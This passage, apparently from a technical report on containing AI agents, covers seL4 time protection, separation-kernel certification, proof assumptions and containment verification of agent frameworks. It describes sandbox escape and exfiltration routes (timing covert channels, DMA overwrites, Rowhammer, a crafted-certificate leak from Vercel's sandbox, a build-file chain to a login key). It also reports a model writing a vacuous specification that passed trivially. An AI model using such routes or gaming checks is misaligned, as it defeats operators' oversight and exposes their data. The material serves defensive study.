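The Arm result for time away from the core is within the noise, but the noise is so large that the test could have missed a leak of a fifth of a bit per signal. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can never prove that a channel is closed.

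Switching domains took about 30 microseconds with time protection, compared with 2 or less without it. Flushing every cache would have taken 271 microseconds on the Intel chip and 414 on the Arm chip. Padding extended the switch to about 60 microseconds, or 0.6% of a 10-millisecond time slice.

The team also ran benchmarks alongside a program that constantly probed the caches. With half the cache, the slower of two programs on the Intel chip lost 5.5% of its speed. On Arm, one program slowed by 0.3% and another ran 2% faster, because the probing program could no longer displace its data.

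The number of colours is probably a bigger obstacle for agent services. The Intel chip's L2 cache has eight colours, so at most eight domains can each have their own, and a server may host far more than eight sandboxes.

### An instruction that resets the core

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that the Intel and Arm chips in these experiments had no instruction to flush some of the state inside the core. The Intel chip couldn't flush its L1 caches without flushing all the others, so the kernel filled the L1 caches with its own data and jumps. This works only if the kernel's developers correctly guessed which entries the caches would replace.

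RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers could add the missing instruction. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues added one called `fence.t` to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. Their first version cleared the caches, TLBs and branch predictors. Through a security analysis, they then found smaller components that could also affect timing, such as the random-number generators that choose which cache line to replace.

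The version they recommend resets everything in the core except the state that programs are supposed to see, such as their registers, so it doesn't depend on a list of leaky components. Before the reset, the processor saves its place in the program, writes changed data back to memory and waits for outstanding memory operations to finish. Another register sets the padding, so the instruction always finishes a fixed number of cycles after the timer interrupt.

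The instruction added 0.13% to the chip's area. It took about 3,000 cycles with a cache that writes changes to memory immediately and 21,000 with one that writes them later. At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches per second, it would use 0.3% or 2.1% of the processor's time, respectively.

CVA6 executes instructions in order, whereas fast server cores reorder them and hold much more hidden state. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extends the idea to OpenC910, a core that reorders instructions, and reports full protection with a performance overhead of 1.0%.

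### A proof without exact latencies

An exact model of timing would need details that manufacturers don't publish, such as how a cache picks the data to replace. Even the order of memory accesses is unknown, because the compiler and the processor can both change it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to prove time protection without these details.

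For each kernel step, the model records only the set of addresses that the step might touch. If the set is {1, 2}, the hardware may read 1 and then write 2, do so in reverse order, or access either address many times. The proof covers every such sequence. The set can safely include addresses that the step never touches, provided they all belong to the running domain.

The proof then makes the most pessimistic assumptions about what T leaves behind:

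- The state inside the core may contain all of T's secrets, but the flush resets it before S runs.
- T's part of the outer caches may contain them too, but S can't observe that part.
- The time may depend on them, but padding sets it to a value that doesn't.

Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, describes the clock in the model as a counter that only goes up. The padding loop has to stop as soon as

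```
clock >= start + worst_case
```

Suppose a switch takes 20 microseconds if T did nothing and 35 if it changed a lot of data. If every switch is padded to 60 microseconds, S starts at the same moment in both cases. The proof doesn't depend on the exact times, only on a switch never taking more than 60 microseconds. Someone still has to establish that limit for the actual chip.

The resulting theorem, checked in Isabelle/HOL, applies to any kernel that has a suitable confidentiality proof, touches only the running domain's addresses and performs the switch correctly. For such a kernel, the hidden processor state that S can observe doesn't depend on T's secrets either.

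The theorem also requires that one domain's hidden state never affect how the hardware orders another domain's memory accesses. A chip would violate this if its prefetcher retained information about T's accesses after the flush. Ge and colleagues' measurements on Intel hardware suggest that such chips exist.

While working on the proof, Buckley and colleagues found a flaw in the original design. The kernel copies shared a little data, and Ge and colleagues had tried to hide traces of its use by reading all of it at every switch. These reads don't reliably leave a cache in a known state, because the result also depends on what the cache held before. In the new version, the kernel copies share almost no data, and the kernel always accesses what they do share in the same order. On the modified RISC-V core, giving each domain its own kernel reduced the leak through kernel code from 9.6 to 0.1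 thousandths of a bit, the level of the noise.

### What remained unproved in September 2026

The conditional theorem doesn't yet apply to seL4, because nobody has finished proving that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions. The team first changed seL4's specification to record each address as the kernel touched it. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison explained that this failed because many existing proofs rely on certain operations leaving the state unchanged, and the recording changed it in more than 125 places. After the team had repaired some of the breakages, more than 685 remained.

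The new approach fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. The team then has to prove as an invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside this set. Because the approach leaves the specification's behaviour unchanged, far fewer proofs break.

In September, the team was still proving this invariant for the abstract specification, but had otherwise connected the specification to the 2023 theorem. It also had to extend the result to the C code by showing that every memory access there stays within the set. All this work covers only single-core 64-bit RISC-V with domains that never communicate, so it provides no timing guarantee for an agent in a virtual machine on an Arm or Intel server.

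### Why shared memory leaks backwards

Most useful systems need some communication. Suppose S is a public data feed and T is a sandbox that processes confidential records. S may send data to T, but T must not send anything back. The obvious design is to share a page of memory that S can write and T can only read.

Even reading changes the cache. When T reads part of the page, the processor may displace other parts from the cache, and S can later tell which parts T used by measuring which of its own accesses are slow. T can therefore send secrets back to S without writing anything. Clearing the page afterwards doesn't help, because the writes that clear it also affect the cache.

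Notifications, seL4's short one-way signals, have a similar problem. To deliver one, the kernel writes to the receiver's memory, and the sender can learn something about the receiver from how long this takes.

Sison reports tests of three ways to share data on existing hardware:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the data between separate buffers at each switch | Closed the channel, but added about 19–34% overhead per page |
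| Reserve colours for shared pages | Wastes cache space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours |
| Reload the shared data at each switch to hide T's accesses | Still leaked when the buffer was too large |

A targeted flush would avoid these problems by resetting only the part of the outer cache that holds the shared page. The RISC-V platform Cheshire now has a cache that can do this, with partitions of adjustable size. In September, the team was still adding padding because the flush's duration could also leak information. Verifying communication that uses the flush is a later step.

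### Amazon's allocation of cores

AWS assigns most EC2 virtual machines their own cores for as long as they run, so the hypervisor doesn't have to flush a core's state between customers. Cheaper "burstable" virtual machines can run one after another on the same core, and the hypervisor clears the core's state at each switch.

The outermost cache is a partial exception because two customers' machines on different cores may share it, although AWS states that they don't use the same cache lines at the same time. Ge and colleagues showed that a spy on one core of an Intel chip could see a pattern in this cache that revealed another core's decryption key. Colouring the cache removed the pattern. An EC2 customer can avoid this risk by choosing a machine large enough to fill a section of the cache, or by renting a dedicated server.

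This is an engineering policy with no published proof, and it applies only between EC2 machines. If an operator runs several customers' sandboxes inside one machine, the operator's own kernel controls which sandboxes share a core.

AWS's encryption library, s2n-tls, evens out the time that certain operations take, and AWS has proved that the remaining differences are negligible. This protects the library's secrets from a timing side channel, but it doesn't stop a script from deliberately leaking data through timing.

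### Compiler defences for WebAssembly

Neither core allocation nor flushing between domains separates WebAssembly modules that run in one process. Speculative execution makes this worse, because a processor that mispredicts a branch may run past a bounds check and briefly load data from outside the sandbox.

Swivel, a compiler that Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this by changing the generated code. It divides a module into straight-line blocks and puts each address mask in the same block as the memory access it protects. Even if the processor guesses the next block wrongly, it still applies the mask before the access. Swivel also restricts where the processor can speculatively jump.

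On standard benchmarks, the versions of Swivel that rely partly on randomisation add less than 10.3% to running time. The stricter versions, which aim to eliminate Spectre attacks, add between 3.3% and 240.2%. Swivel's developers supported the design with informal arguments and test attacks, not a machine-checked proof. Swivel also does not stop two cooperating modules from signalling through the cache without speculation.

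Wasmtime's default protection against speculative attacks is also unproved. The proofs of Cranelift's rules compare the results of instructions, so they don't rule out a leak that leaves every result correct.

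## Separation kernels and security certification

Putting an agent, a tool broker, a credential store and a network filter in separate compartments follows an idea from Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). Rushby proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate computers, each with one job, joined by known wires. If the jobs have to share one processor, a small kernel should make that machine indistinguishable, for the software in each compartment, from the separate computers. Rushby called this a separation kernel. Aircraft makers and defence agencies adopted the design, and the US government wrote certification rules for it.

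### Cutting the wires

Earlier security kernels enforced one rule across the whole machine, such as never letting secret data flow into a less secret file. A print spooler has to break this rule. It must run at the highest level to read everyone's print jobs, but then it can't delete a low-level job after printing it, because deletion counts as writing. Designers therefore exempted the spooler and similar programs, but each exempted program then needed its own proof, and nobody had clearly defined what to prove. With a separation kernel, the spooler gets its own compartment and specification, and the kernel only has to keep the compartments apart.

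Proving that two compartments communicate only through declared channels is harder than proving that they don't communicate at all. Rushby reduced the first problem to the second by cutting the declared channels. Suppose the compartments RED and BLACK share a buffer X. Rushby replaces each reference to X with a reference to a new buffer, X1 in RED and X2 in BLACK. If RED and BLACK are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

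To prove isolation, let `red(s)` be the private computer that RED sees when the real machine is in state *s*, and let `black(s)` be BLACK's. Whenever the real machine carries out an operation for RED and moves from *s* to *t*, two equations must hold:

```
red(t)   = the result of RED's operation on red(s)
black(t) = black(s)
```

Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. For example, activity by BLACK's disk must not change what RED sees.

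An older method of checking kernels rejected any operation for the RED compartment that accessed the BLACK compartment's data. It therefore rejected the switch from RED to BLACK, which saves RED's registers and loads BLACK's. Rushby's equations accept the switch, because BLACK's register values are the same whether they are in memory or in the processor.

Rushby's example was a working kernel that a British defence laboratory built for the PDP-11/34. It took up about 5,000 words of memory. Each compartment had a fixed block of memory and ran until it gave up its turn. The machine had no IOMMU, so the designers banned devices from accessing memory directly. An agent that needs a graphics processor couldn't run under such a ban.

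### Partitions in aircraft

Aircraft computers use the same kind of kernel for safety. The certification standard DO-178B sorted software into five levels by how dangerous a failure would be, from A (most dangerous) to E. Without partitions, all the software on a shared computer would have to meet the level required for the most critical program. A separation kernel gives each partition fixed memory and processor time, so a fault in a less critical program can't make a more critical one miss a deadline.

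In defence systems, partitions hold data of different classifications. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) describes a US Navy training system with four simultaneous encryption channels, ranging from unclassified to top secret.

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept the five levels. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For `if (owned && unmapped)`, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only `owned` false and one with only `unmapped` false. These tests cover only the conditions already in the code, so they could have missed SeKVM's large-page bug, a missing ownership check, unless a written requirement called for that check.

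DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers substitute formal proof for some reviews and tests. They must justify the method and its assumptions, and still test the software on the real hardware. Both documents cover safety, while separate standards, including DO-326A, cover deliberate attacks.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A protection profile sets out requirements for a class of products, such as separation kernels. A security target lists the security claims for one product, along with the configuration and assumptions they depend on. A licensed laboratory checks the product against its security target, and a government body reviews the work and issues the certificate.

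Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and measure how thorough the evaluation was. Levels 1 to 4 rely on testing, design documents and review. In version 3.1 of the standard, the top three add the following:

| Level | Models and design | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| EAL5 | Semiformal specification and design | Developer tests every module; evaluators attack with moderate skill and resources |
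| EAL6 | Formal model of the security policy | Tests cover every interface completely; evaluators attack with high skill and resources |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and high-level design, with proofs that they correspond | Tests reach down to the source code; evaluators repeat all of the developer's tests |

A plus sign after a level means that the evaluation included some stricter requirements. In *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, Richards (2010) says that "formal" means mathematics with machine-checked proofs. "Semiformal" is less strict, and for the kernel Richards analysed, it meant that a machine had checked only some of the proofs.

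Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the source code. It requires proofs connecting the policy, the specification and the design, but the argument that the code implements the design can be written in ordinary language.

### INTEGRITY-178B and the US profile

The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) in June 2007. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the first profile the US government had sanctioned for highly robust products. In September 2008, INTEGRITY-178B, an avionics kernel from Green Hills Software, became the first product certified against the SKPP.

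Richards explains the formal part of the evaluation. The team modelled the kernel in the theorem prover ACL2 and proved a theorem about which parts of its state can influence which others. Suppose the state has *n* parts. The theorem imagines *n* copies of the kernel, each computing the new value of one part. A graph lists which old values each copy receives. The theorem requires that the copies together produce the same new state as the real kernel:

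```
(equal (system state) (system* graph state))
```

Suppose the graph for the earlier two-register machine gives the copy that computes *p* only the old value of *p*. The theorem holds for `inc`, which adds 1 to *p*, but fails for `add`, because the new value of *p* then also depends on *k*. Adding *k* to the graph would make the theorem true again, so the proof shows only that the graph is complete. Somebody still has to check that the graph permits only the intended flows.

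The ACL2 model of INTEGRITY-178B corresponds one-to-one with the C code and uses macros that make ACL2 look like C, so that reviewers could compare the two by eye. For seL4's proof, a tool translates the C code, which leaves less room for human error. The INTEGRITY-178B team analysed the kernel's hardware-specific part only informally, so that the formal evidence could apply to several processors.

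The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA-managed body that oversees US evaluations, published the results in *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008). Public lists give the kernel's level as EAL6+, but according to the report it technically meets no EAL, because the SKPP's requirements don't match any of the standard packages. The developer's automated tests covered every instruction and every branch, and an NSA team attacked the kernel on the real board.

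The certificate applies to one version of the kernel on one circuit board with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. The evaluated configuration ran no device drivers in privileged mode. A trained person must write a static configuration file that defines the partitions and the permitted flows.

If covert channels remain, the evaluation assumes that the programs in the partitions can be trusted not to exploit them. An operator who treats every model-written script as hostile can't make that assumption. The kernel can close most of these channels and slow the others, with some loss of performance, but customers who need a numerical limit have to get further analysis from Green Hills.

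### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The NSA withdrew the SKPP in 2011. Its *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with maintaining assurance, scalability, cost and complexity when evaluators applied the profile to complex commodity platforms. Aviation Today reports that the agency still considered separation kernels a sound design but wanted evidence about a whole system in its context and would no longer support certifying kernels by themselves.

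A certified kernel could work correctly while a badly written configuration file gave a program access to another partition's data. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a kernel certificate, but it also applies to a proof of the kernel, which likewise takes the distribution of permissions as given.

NIAP still evaluates hypervisors, under its *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (2025). European groups wrote their own profiles for separation kernels. EURO-MILS's *Protection Profile ‘Multiple Independent Levels of Security’* (2016) requires at least EAL5 with additions, and certMILS's *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile* (2018) has optional modules for extra functions.

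### Which certificates are still valid

The table gives the status of four certificates in December 2026:

| Kernel | Issued | Level | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B | September 2008, US | EAL6+ | PowerPC 750CXe on one board | Archived; expired July 2012 |
| INTEGRITY-178B 4.2 | January 2011, US | EAL6+ | Same board | Past today's five-year limit |
| PikeOS 4.2.4 | March 2022, Germany | EAL3+ | Listed in its security target | Valid until March 2027 |
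| PikeOS 5.1.3 | September 2022, Germany | EAL5+ | x86-64, Armv8 or PowerPC | Valid until September 2027 |

The dates come from NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), BSI's *PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3* (2022), and the entries for INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS 4.2.4 in the certificate database sec-certs. BSI is Germany's information security agency.

PikeOS, from the German company SYSGO, shows why products can't be compared by assurance level alone. The additions to the 5.1.3 certificate include AVA_VAN.5, the same resistance to attack that EAL7 requires, but not the formal model of the security policy that EAL6 requires. According to BSI, the product doesn't conform to any protection profile, so a buyer has to read its security target to find out what the laboratory checked. Researchers verified some of an earlier version's code with VCC, the tool used on Hyper-V, but the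 certificate doesn't depend on a proof of the whole kernel.

LynxSecure, from the US company Lynx, has no SKPP certificate. Green Hills stated in 2020 that its own kernel was the only operating system certified to the profile, which had closed in 2011.

ProvenCore, a kernel for Arm processors from the French company ProvenRun, has received an EAL7 certificate in France. Its developers wrote it in a language designed for proof and generate C code from that source.

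Muen is an open-source separation kernel for Intel processors, developed at a Swiss university. It has no security certificate, but a proof shows that its source code, written in the SPARK subset of Ada, is free of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. This is a much weaker property than seL4's functional correctness, since a kernel could map the wrong page without causing a run-time error.

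### What happens when the code changes

A developer who fixes a security flaw in a kernel with a machine-checked proof can rerun the proof and repair it if it fails. A certificate, however, covers only the version that the laboratory evaluated. Even after a one-line fix, the developer has to apply for certificate maintenance or a new evaluation, and until that finishes, customers must choose between the certified version and the corrected one.

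Neither a security certification nor a proof automatically transfers to new hardware. Green Hills obtained a maintenance update to its certification in July 2009 to cover INTEGRITY-178B on a processor board for the Joint Strike Fighter, and seL4 has separate proofs for each architecture.

In 2020, a SYSGO spokesman told Aviation Today that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had maintained the SKPP certificates since 2011, so flaws found later would remain in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this "technically correct" but irrelevant, because the company gives customers newer versions with evidence of the same standard. He added that the public vulnerability database had no entries for INTEGRITY-178.

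That is weak evidence for a closed-source product that few outsiders can test. Heiser cites critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. These vulnerabilities don't contradict Jaenicke, since INTEGRITY and INTEGRITY-178 are different products, but they show that a small kernel and careful engineering don't guarantee safety.

The certifiers also have a good argument, because a proof that C code refines its specification doesn't cover several of the threats in NIAP's report. These include tampering during delivery, faulty installation, a configuration file that doesn't match the operator's intentions, and an unsafe state after a restart. A laboratory can also find faults in the parts of a system that a proof assumes are correct. seL4's crash during cache maintenance, for example, was in such code, and an attacker testing a real board might have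 found it.

### seL4 and certification in 2026

seL4 appears to have no Common Criteria certificate. The project's page *Verification* states that its proofs exceed what the Common Criteria, DO-178C and the car safety standard ISO 26262 require for software development at their strictest levels. That is plausible for the kernel's code, but a certificate would also need test records, user guidance and evidence about delivery and maintenance.

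Although seL4 has no certificate, Heiser reports that national security systems use it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with it since 2016. The company Kry10 has written a manual on building certifiable safety-critical systems with its seL4-based operating system. ABB, which makes control systems for power and transport, is evaluating seL4 partly because isolation could let it update ordinary components with little recertification of the safety functions beside them.

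Regulators have been slow to require formal proof. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit described a deadlock in which authorities won't mandate proof until the tools and suppliers are mature, while companies won't invest in them until there is a market.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may help. It applies fully from December 2027 to hardware and software sold in the EU, and authorities will presume that products comply if they follow its harmonised standards. The draft standard for operating systems originally didn't mention formal verification, so a verified kernel would have needed extra, weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

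June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding formal verification to the standard as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted all three additions, though the standard isn't final. A company that ships seL4 on an Intel server would still need other evidence for integrity and confidentiality.

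## Matching proof assumptions to a deployed sandbox

An isolation theorem applies to the machine running the agent only if its assumptions hold there, so the operator has to check them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions, most of which apply in some form to other isolation layers. One of them, that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, is known to be false because the model leaves out timing channels.

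### Boot code

A proof by induction needs a safe starting state. In seL4, about 1,200 lines of start-up code create that state, and the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also assumes that the boot loader put the right kernel into memory. If start-up left a page of one program's memory mapped into another's, the theorem wouldn't apply to anything that happened afterwards.

Reviewers can check what the start-up code does. The seL4 team also once proved an earlier version of it correct against an executable specification. To check which code a machine started, an operator can use measured boot. Each stage computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next stage before running it, and a security chip adds the hash to a register:

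```
new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)
```

Software can't set this register directly, so its final value depends on every stage and the order in which the stages ran. In attestation, the chip signs the value together with a random number the operator has just sent, so an attacker can't replay an old answer. An operator who built the kernel from a verified configuration can calculate the expected value and withhold credentials from any machine that reports a different one.

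Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct. It also relies on the early boot stages to measure the later ones correctly. An attacker who takes over the firmware after its own measurement can load a modified kernel and record the hash of the original.

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the flaw can bypass Secure Boot, which lets a boot stage run only if it has a valid signature. Anthropic warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Until then, an attacker may be able to start an affected server with code the operator never approved.

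### Assembly, caches and address translation

seL4 has about 340 lines of Arm assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling the hardware. If this code failed to save or restore a register, one program could read or change another's data even though the C code was correct.

The defect that let one guest kernel overwrite another's `PAR_EL1` register was a mistake of this kind. The register holds the result when a guest kernel asks the processor to translate an address. The seL4 Foundation rated the defect medium severity because it affected only this register and only guest kernels, not the programs running on them. The defect was present on AArch64 from version 9.0.0 in April 2018 until July 2026, more than a year after Proofcraft finished the AArch64 integrity proof in April 2025.

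The proof also assumes that caches and the TLB don't affect the kernel's behaviour, which is true only if the kernel manages them correctly. Mistakes can cause failures such as the cache-maintenance crash on 32-bit Arm. The release that fixed that crash also added a missing barrier to the operation that programs use after writing new machine code. Without the barrier, the processor could continue before the operation had finished and possibly execute old instructions. SeKVM's proof assumes less about caches and TLBs because its hardware model includes them.

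The kernel's own memory accesses also go through page tables, and the proof assumes that these accesses behave in a standard way. The seL4 team listed the conditions the kernel must meet for this assumption to hold and proved that it meets them. But Isabelle can't check whether the list is complete, so this part of the argument depends on human judgement.

The developers review all this code by hand, and the audit before version 17.0.0 covered code outside the proofs. Projects such as Islaris show that machine-checked proofs of assembly are possible, but nobody has yet combined such proofs with seL4's.

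### Processors and memory chips

Heiser warns that the theorems guarantee nothing if the hardware is faulty or somebody can make it misbehave. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Suppose a page-table entry gives a script the page at 0x52000, and the page at 0x53000 belongs to another customer. The addresses differ in one bit, so flipping that bit in the entry would give the script the other customer's page, even though the kernel made no mistake.

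Processors can also fail to enforce memory protection. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read kernel memory that the page tables should have protected. The release notes for seL4 version 9.0.0 (2018) describe a defence for x86-64 that keeps only a small part of the kernel in the address space while user programs run. Operators can turn this defence off when they build the kernel, so they need to know whether their processor is vulnerable.

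Only the manufacturer can inspect a commercial processor's design. Operators can install the manufacturer's updates, read its published list of faults and buy error-correcting memory, which makes Rowhammer attacks harder but not impossible. Heiser points out that nothing guarantees that a given chip follows the formal specification of its instruction set.

### Devices that access memory

Suppose a script takes over a disk driver, and the disk's controller can access memory directly. The driver has no capability to the page at 0x52000, so it can't write there itself. But it can command the controller to copy a block there by writing to the controller's registers. seL4 checks that the driver may write to these registers but doesn't interpret the values it writes. If 0x52000 holds a page table, the script can replace it with one that maps all of the machine's memory.

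This attack doesn't contradict the integrity theorem, because every instruction the processor executed was allowed. The theorem assumes that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave properly. Gerwin Klein, one of the leaders of the verification, confirmed on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel doesn't enforce this assumption and that doing so is generally impossible. Without an IOMMU, he wrote, an operator must trust the drivers and the devices, or give programs no access to such devices. Denying access is sometimes enough for a simple system.

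With an IOMMU, the kernel can limit the disk to its driver's buffers, so the disk's writes to any other memory fail. Klein thought this made the case for trusting the system far simpler. But seL4's proofs don't cover the IOMMU, so an operator who turns it on is no longer strictly running the verified kernel. Leaving it off means trusting every device and driver. Turning it on is probably safer for a system with a complex device such as a graphics processor, because the small amount of unverified kernel code is easier to review than the device and its driver.

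Some boards don't offer this choice. seL4's *Supported platforms* shows no System MMU support for the Raspberry Pi 4 or 5, for example.

An IOMMU also needs correct settings for which unit controls which device, and these vary by board. *DMA device containment (smmuman)* explains that QNX's IOMMU manager gets them from the firmware and from the user, whose entries normally take priority. A wrong entry could leave a device unrestricted, so operators should test the settings by having a device attempt a forbidden write to a harmless page. They should also check that the system won't start without protection, because QNX's documentation describes one kind of guest, whose addresses match the machine's physical ones, that starts even if the manager isn't running.

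The kernel also has to change the tables safely, as the IOMMU bug in Hyperkernel showed.

A guest with only virtual devices would have to take over the component that drives the real disk before it could carry out the disk attack. A guest that controls a physical graphics processor can attempt the attack immediately.

On some architectures, writing to a device's read-only register can halt the whole system, even if the device never accesses memory. The seL4 project therefore requires a verified driver, or a verified component that checks the driver's accesses.

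### Set-up and specification

A kernel can enforce only the permissions it is given. If the description of the four-compartment agent system mistakenly gave the network filter a capability to the credential store's page, the filter could read the key and every kernel theorem would still hold. In *V ⋁ ¬V?*, Andronick warns against assuming that a whole system enforces isolation because its kernel is verified. The system also needs a suitable policy, correct initialisation and correct trusted components.

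The proof of seL4's initialiser isn't finished for AArch64, and even once it is, somebody will have to review the description. It also helps to run a test program inside the sandbox before each session and confirm that the program can't reach forbidden files and servers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet.

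The specification can be wrong as well. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a proof establishes exactly what its authors stated, which may not be what they meant. Komodo's first integrity property had such a gap. Reviewers can reduce this risk by proving general properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality, or by running the specification against the real system, as the pKVM team did. They can't prove that it captures everything people expect, because those expectations aren't formal.

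### Three deployments compared

The table compares three places where an operator might run an agent. The first is a Jetson TX2, the board the seL4 Foundation lists for its AArch64 configuration. "Checked" means people have reviewed or tested something but not proved it. "Trust" means the operator has to rely on the supplier or the hardware. AWS may check more than it publishes.

| Assumption | seL4 on a Jetson TX2 | Graviton5 instance | MicroVM or Wasm runtime on an x86 server |
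|---|---|---|---|
| The isolation code follows its specification | Proved for the C code | Proved for core hypercalls | Checked |
| The compiler is correct | Trust | Trust | Trust |
| The machine starts correctly | Checked | Trust | Checked, with measured boot |
| Assembly, caches and address translation work | Checked | Trust | Checked |
| The hardware follows its manual | Trust | Trust | Trust |
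| Devices reach only permitted memory | Trust | Trust | Checked |
| The set-up matches the operator's intentions | Checked | Checked for the customer's settings; trust for AWS's | Checked |
| The specification says what people meant | Proved in part | Proved in part | No complete specification |

Having the fewest entries marked "trust" doesn't make the third column the safest, because "checked" can mean different things. On seL4, it can mean that experts have reviewed 340 lines of assembly, while on the x86 server it can mean that developers have tested a kernel with tens of millions of lines. The x86 server's device entry assumes that the script gets no physical device. WebAssembly's formal specification doesn't cover the functions a module imports.

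The first column applies only to the exact configuration the proofs cover. The kernel may use only one of the TX2's six processor cores, and each compartment needs its own scheduler domain. If the operator enables a second core or the System MMU, or uses Microkit with its MCS kernel, the first entry changes from "proved" to "checked". The operator can build from `AARCH64_verified.cmake` to avoid making these changes by accident. The build also produces `kernel_all_pp.c`, the preprocessed source on which the proofs are based, so a reviewer can compare it with the proved version.

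### Permitted channels

Even if every assumption holds, a script can still misuse the access it has. For example, an operator may let a sandbox contact only approved servers, but that rule doesn't control what those servers do next. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security company AIR got data out of Vercel's sandbox by using a specially made certificate. The certificate caused an approved server to contact a forbidden server that AIR had chosen, so the sandbox never connected to the forbidden server directly. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a fix.

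A proof of Firecracker, which Vercel uses, wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the data left through a permitted connection. A broker that builds each outgoing request from a few checked fields protects better than a list of server names, since the script can't add a certificate or anything else of its own.

Credentials inside the sandbox cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent has a key for a code-hosting site and permission to contact that site. A script it runs may be able to upload a private repository to another account there, and a rule that filters by server name wouldn't block the upload because both accounts use the same server name. The operator can keep the key in a broker outside the sandbox, or issue one that works for a single repository and expires within minutes.

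Files can carry an attack out of the sandbox later. Suppose a script may write only to the project folder, and it adds a command to the project's build file. The isolation layer correctly allows this. When the developer later runs the build outside the sandbox, the command runs with the developer's permissions and can read the private login key. The policy seemed to separate the script from the key, but it allowed a chain of three steps:

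```
script → build file → developer's shell → login key
```

To find such chains, an operator has to list every program that will execute or interpret the sandbox's output, including editors, test runners and automatic build services. The safest approach is to run those programs in a sandbox too. If they run outside one, someone should review the changes first, and the script shouldn't be able to write to files that run automatically.

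### Proofs about the agent framework

Some of these policies could have proofs of their own. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the software that carries out a model's requests. They chose PocketFlow, a small framework that represents an agent as a graph of steps, and used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny compiles the verified program to Python.

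In the proof, the language model is a function without a body that returns an `Action`. The verifier knows nothing about how the function chooses, so it has to consider every possible action. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions, just as seL4's proofs don't depend on what a user program does. In simplified form, it is:

```
for every sequence of actions the model might choose,
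every external effect the framework produces satisfies the policy
```

The PocketFlow policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. If the workspace is `/work`, the framework must reject a model-generated request to read `/home/dev/key`. The proof shows that an abstract model of the framework obeys the policy and that the detailed model refines the abstract one.

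Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, to stop it from just describing what the code already did. They also deliberately damaged each proof and required the verifier to reject the damaged version.

These checks missed one kind of failure, where a specification passes without constraining the agent's behaviour. In a comparison run where the model could see the code, the safety property's template had no field that matched what the agent did. The model left the template's field empty, which made the property trivially true. For example, the rule "every recorded read is inside the workspace" always holds if the program never records a read.

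The theorem also assumes effect exclusivity, meaning the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified actions. Bugs in Python, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware could break this assumption, and so could a difference between the formal model and the real system. For instance, if the framework checks only a file's name, a symbolic link inside the workspace could lead the operating system to a file outside it.

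For a coding agent, the main difficulty is choosing which actions to permit. If one of them is "run this shell command", the theorem shows only that the framework ran a permitted command, and places no limits on what the command does. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and recommend using a sandbox as well.

The two kinds of proof could work together in the four-compartment design. The broker accepts only a few kinds of request, so it would suit containment verification, which could show that the broker rejects requests outside the policy. The kernel's theorems would show that the guest can't bypass the broker to reach the credential store. The network filter would need its own proof, since the guest can also send data through it. A broker compiled from Dafny to Python would need a Python interpreter inside its compartment, and a bug in that interpreter could undermine the proof.
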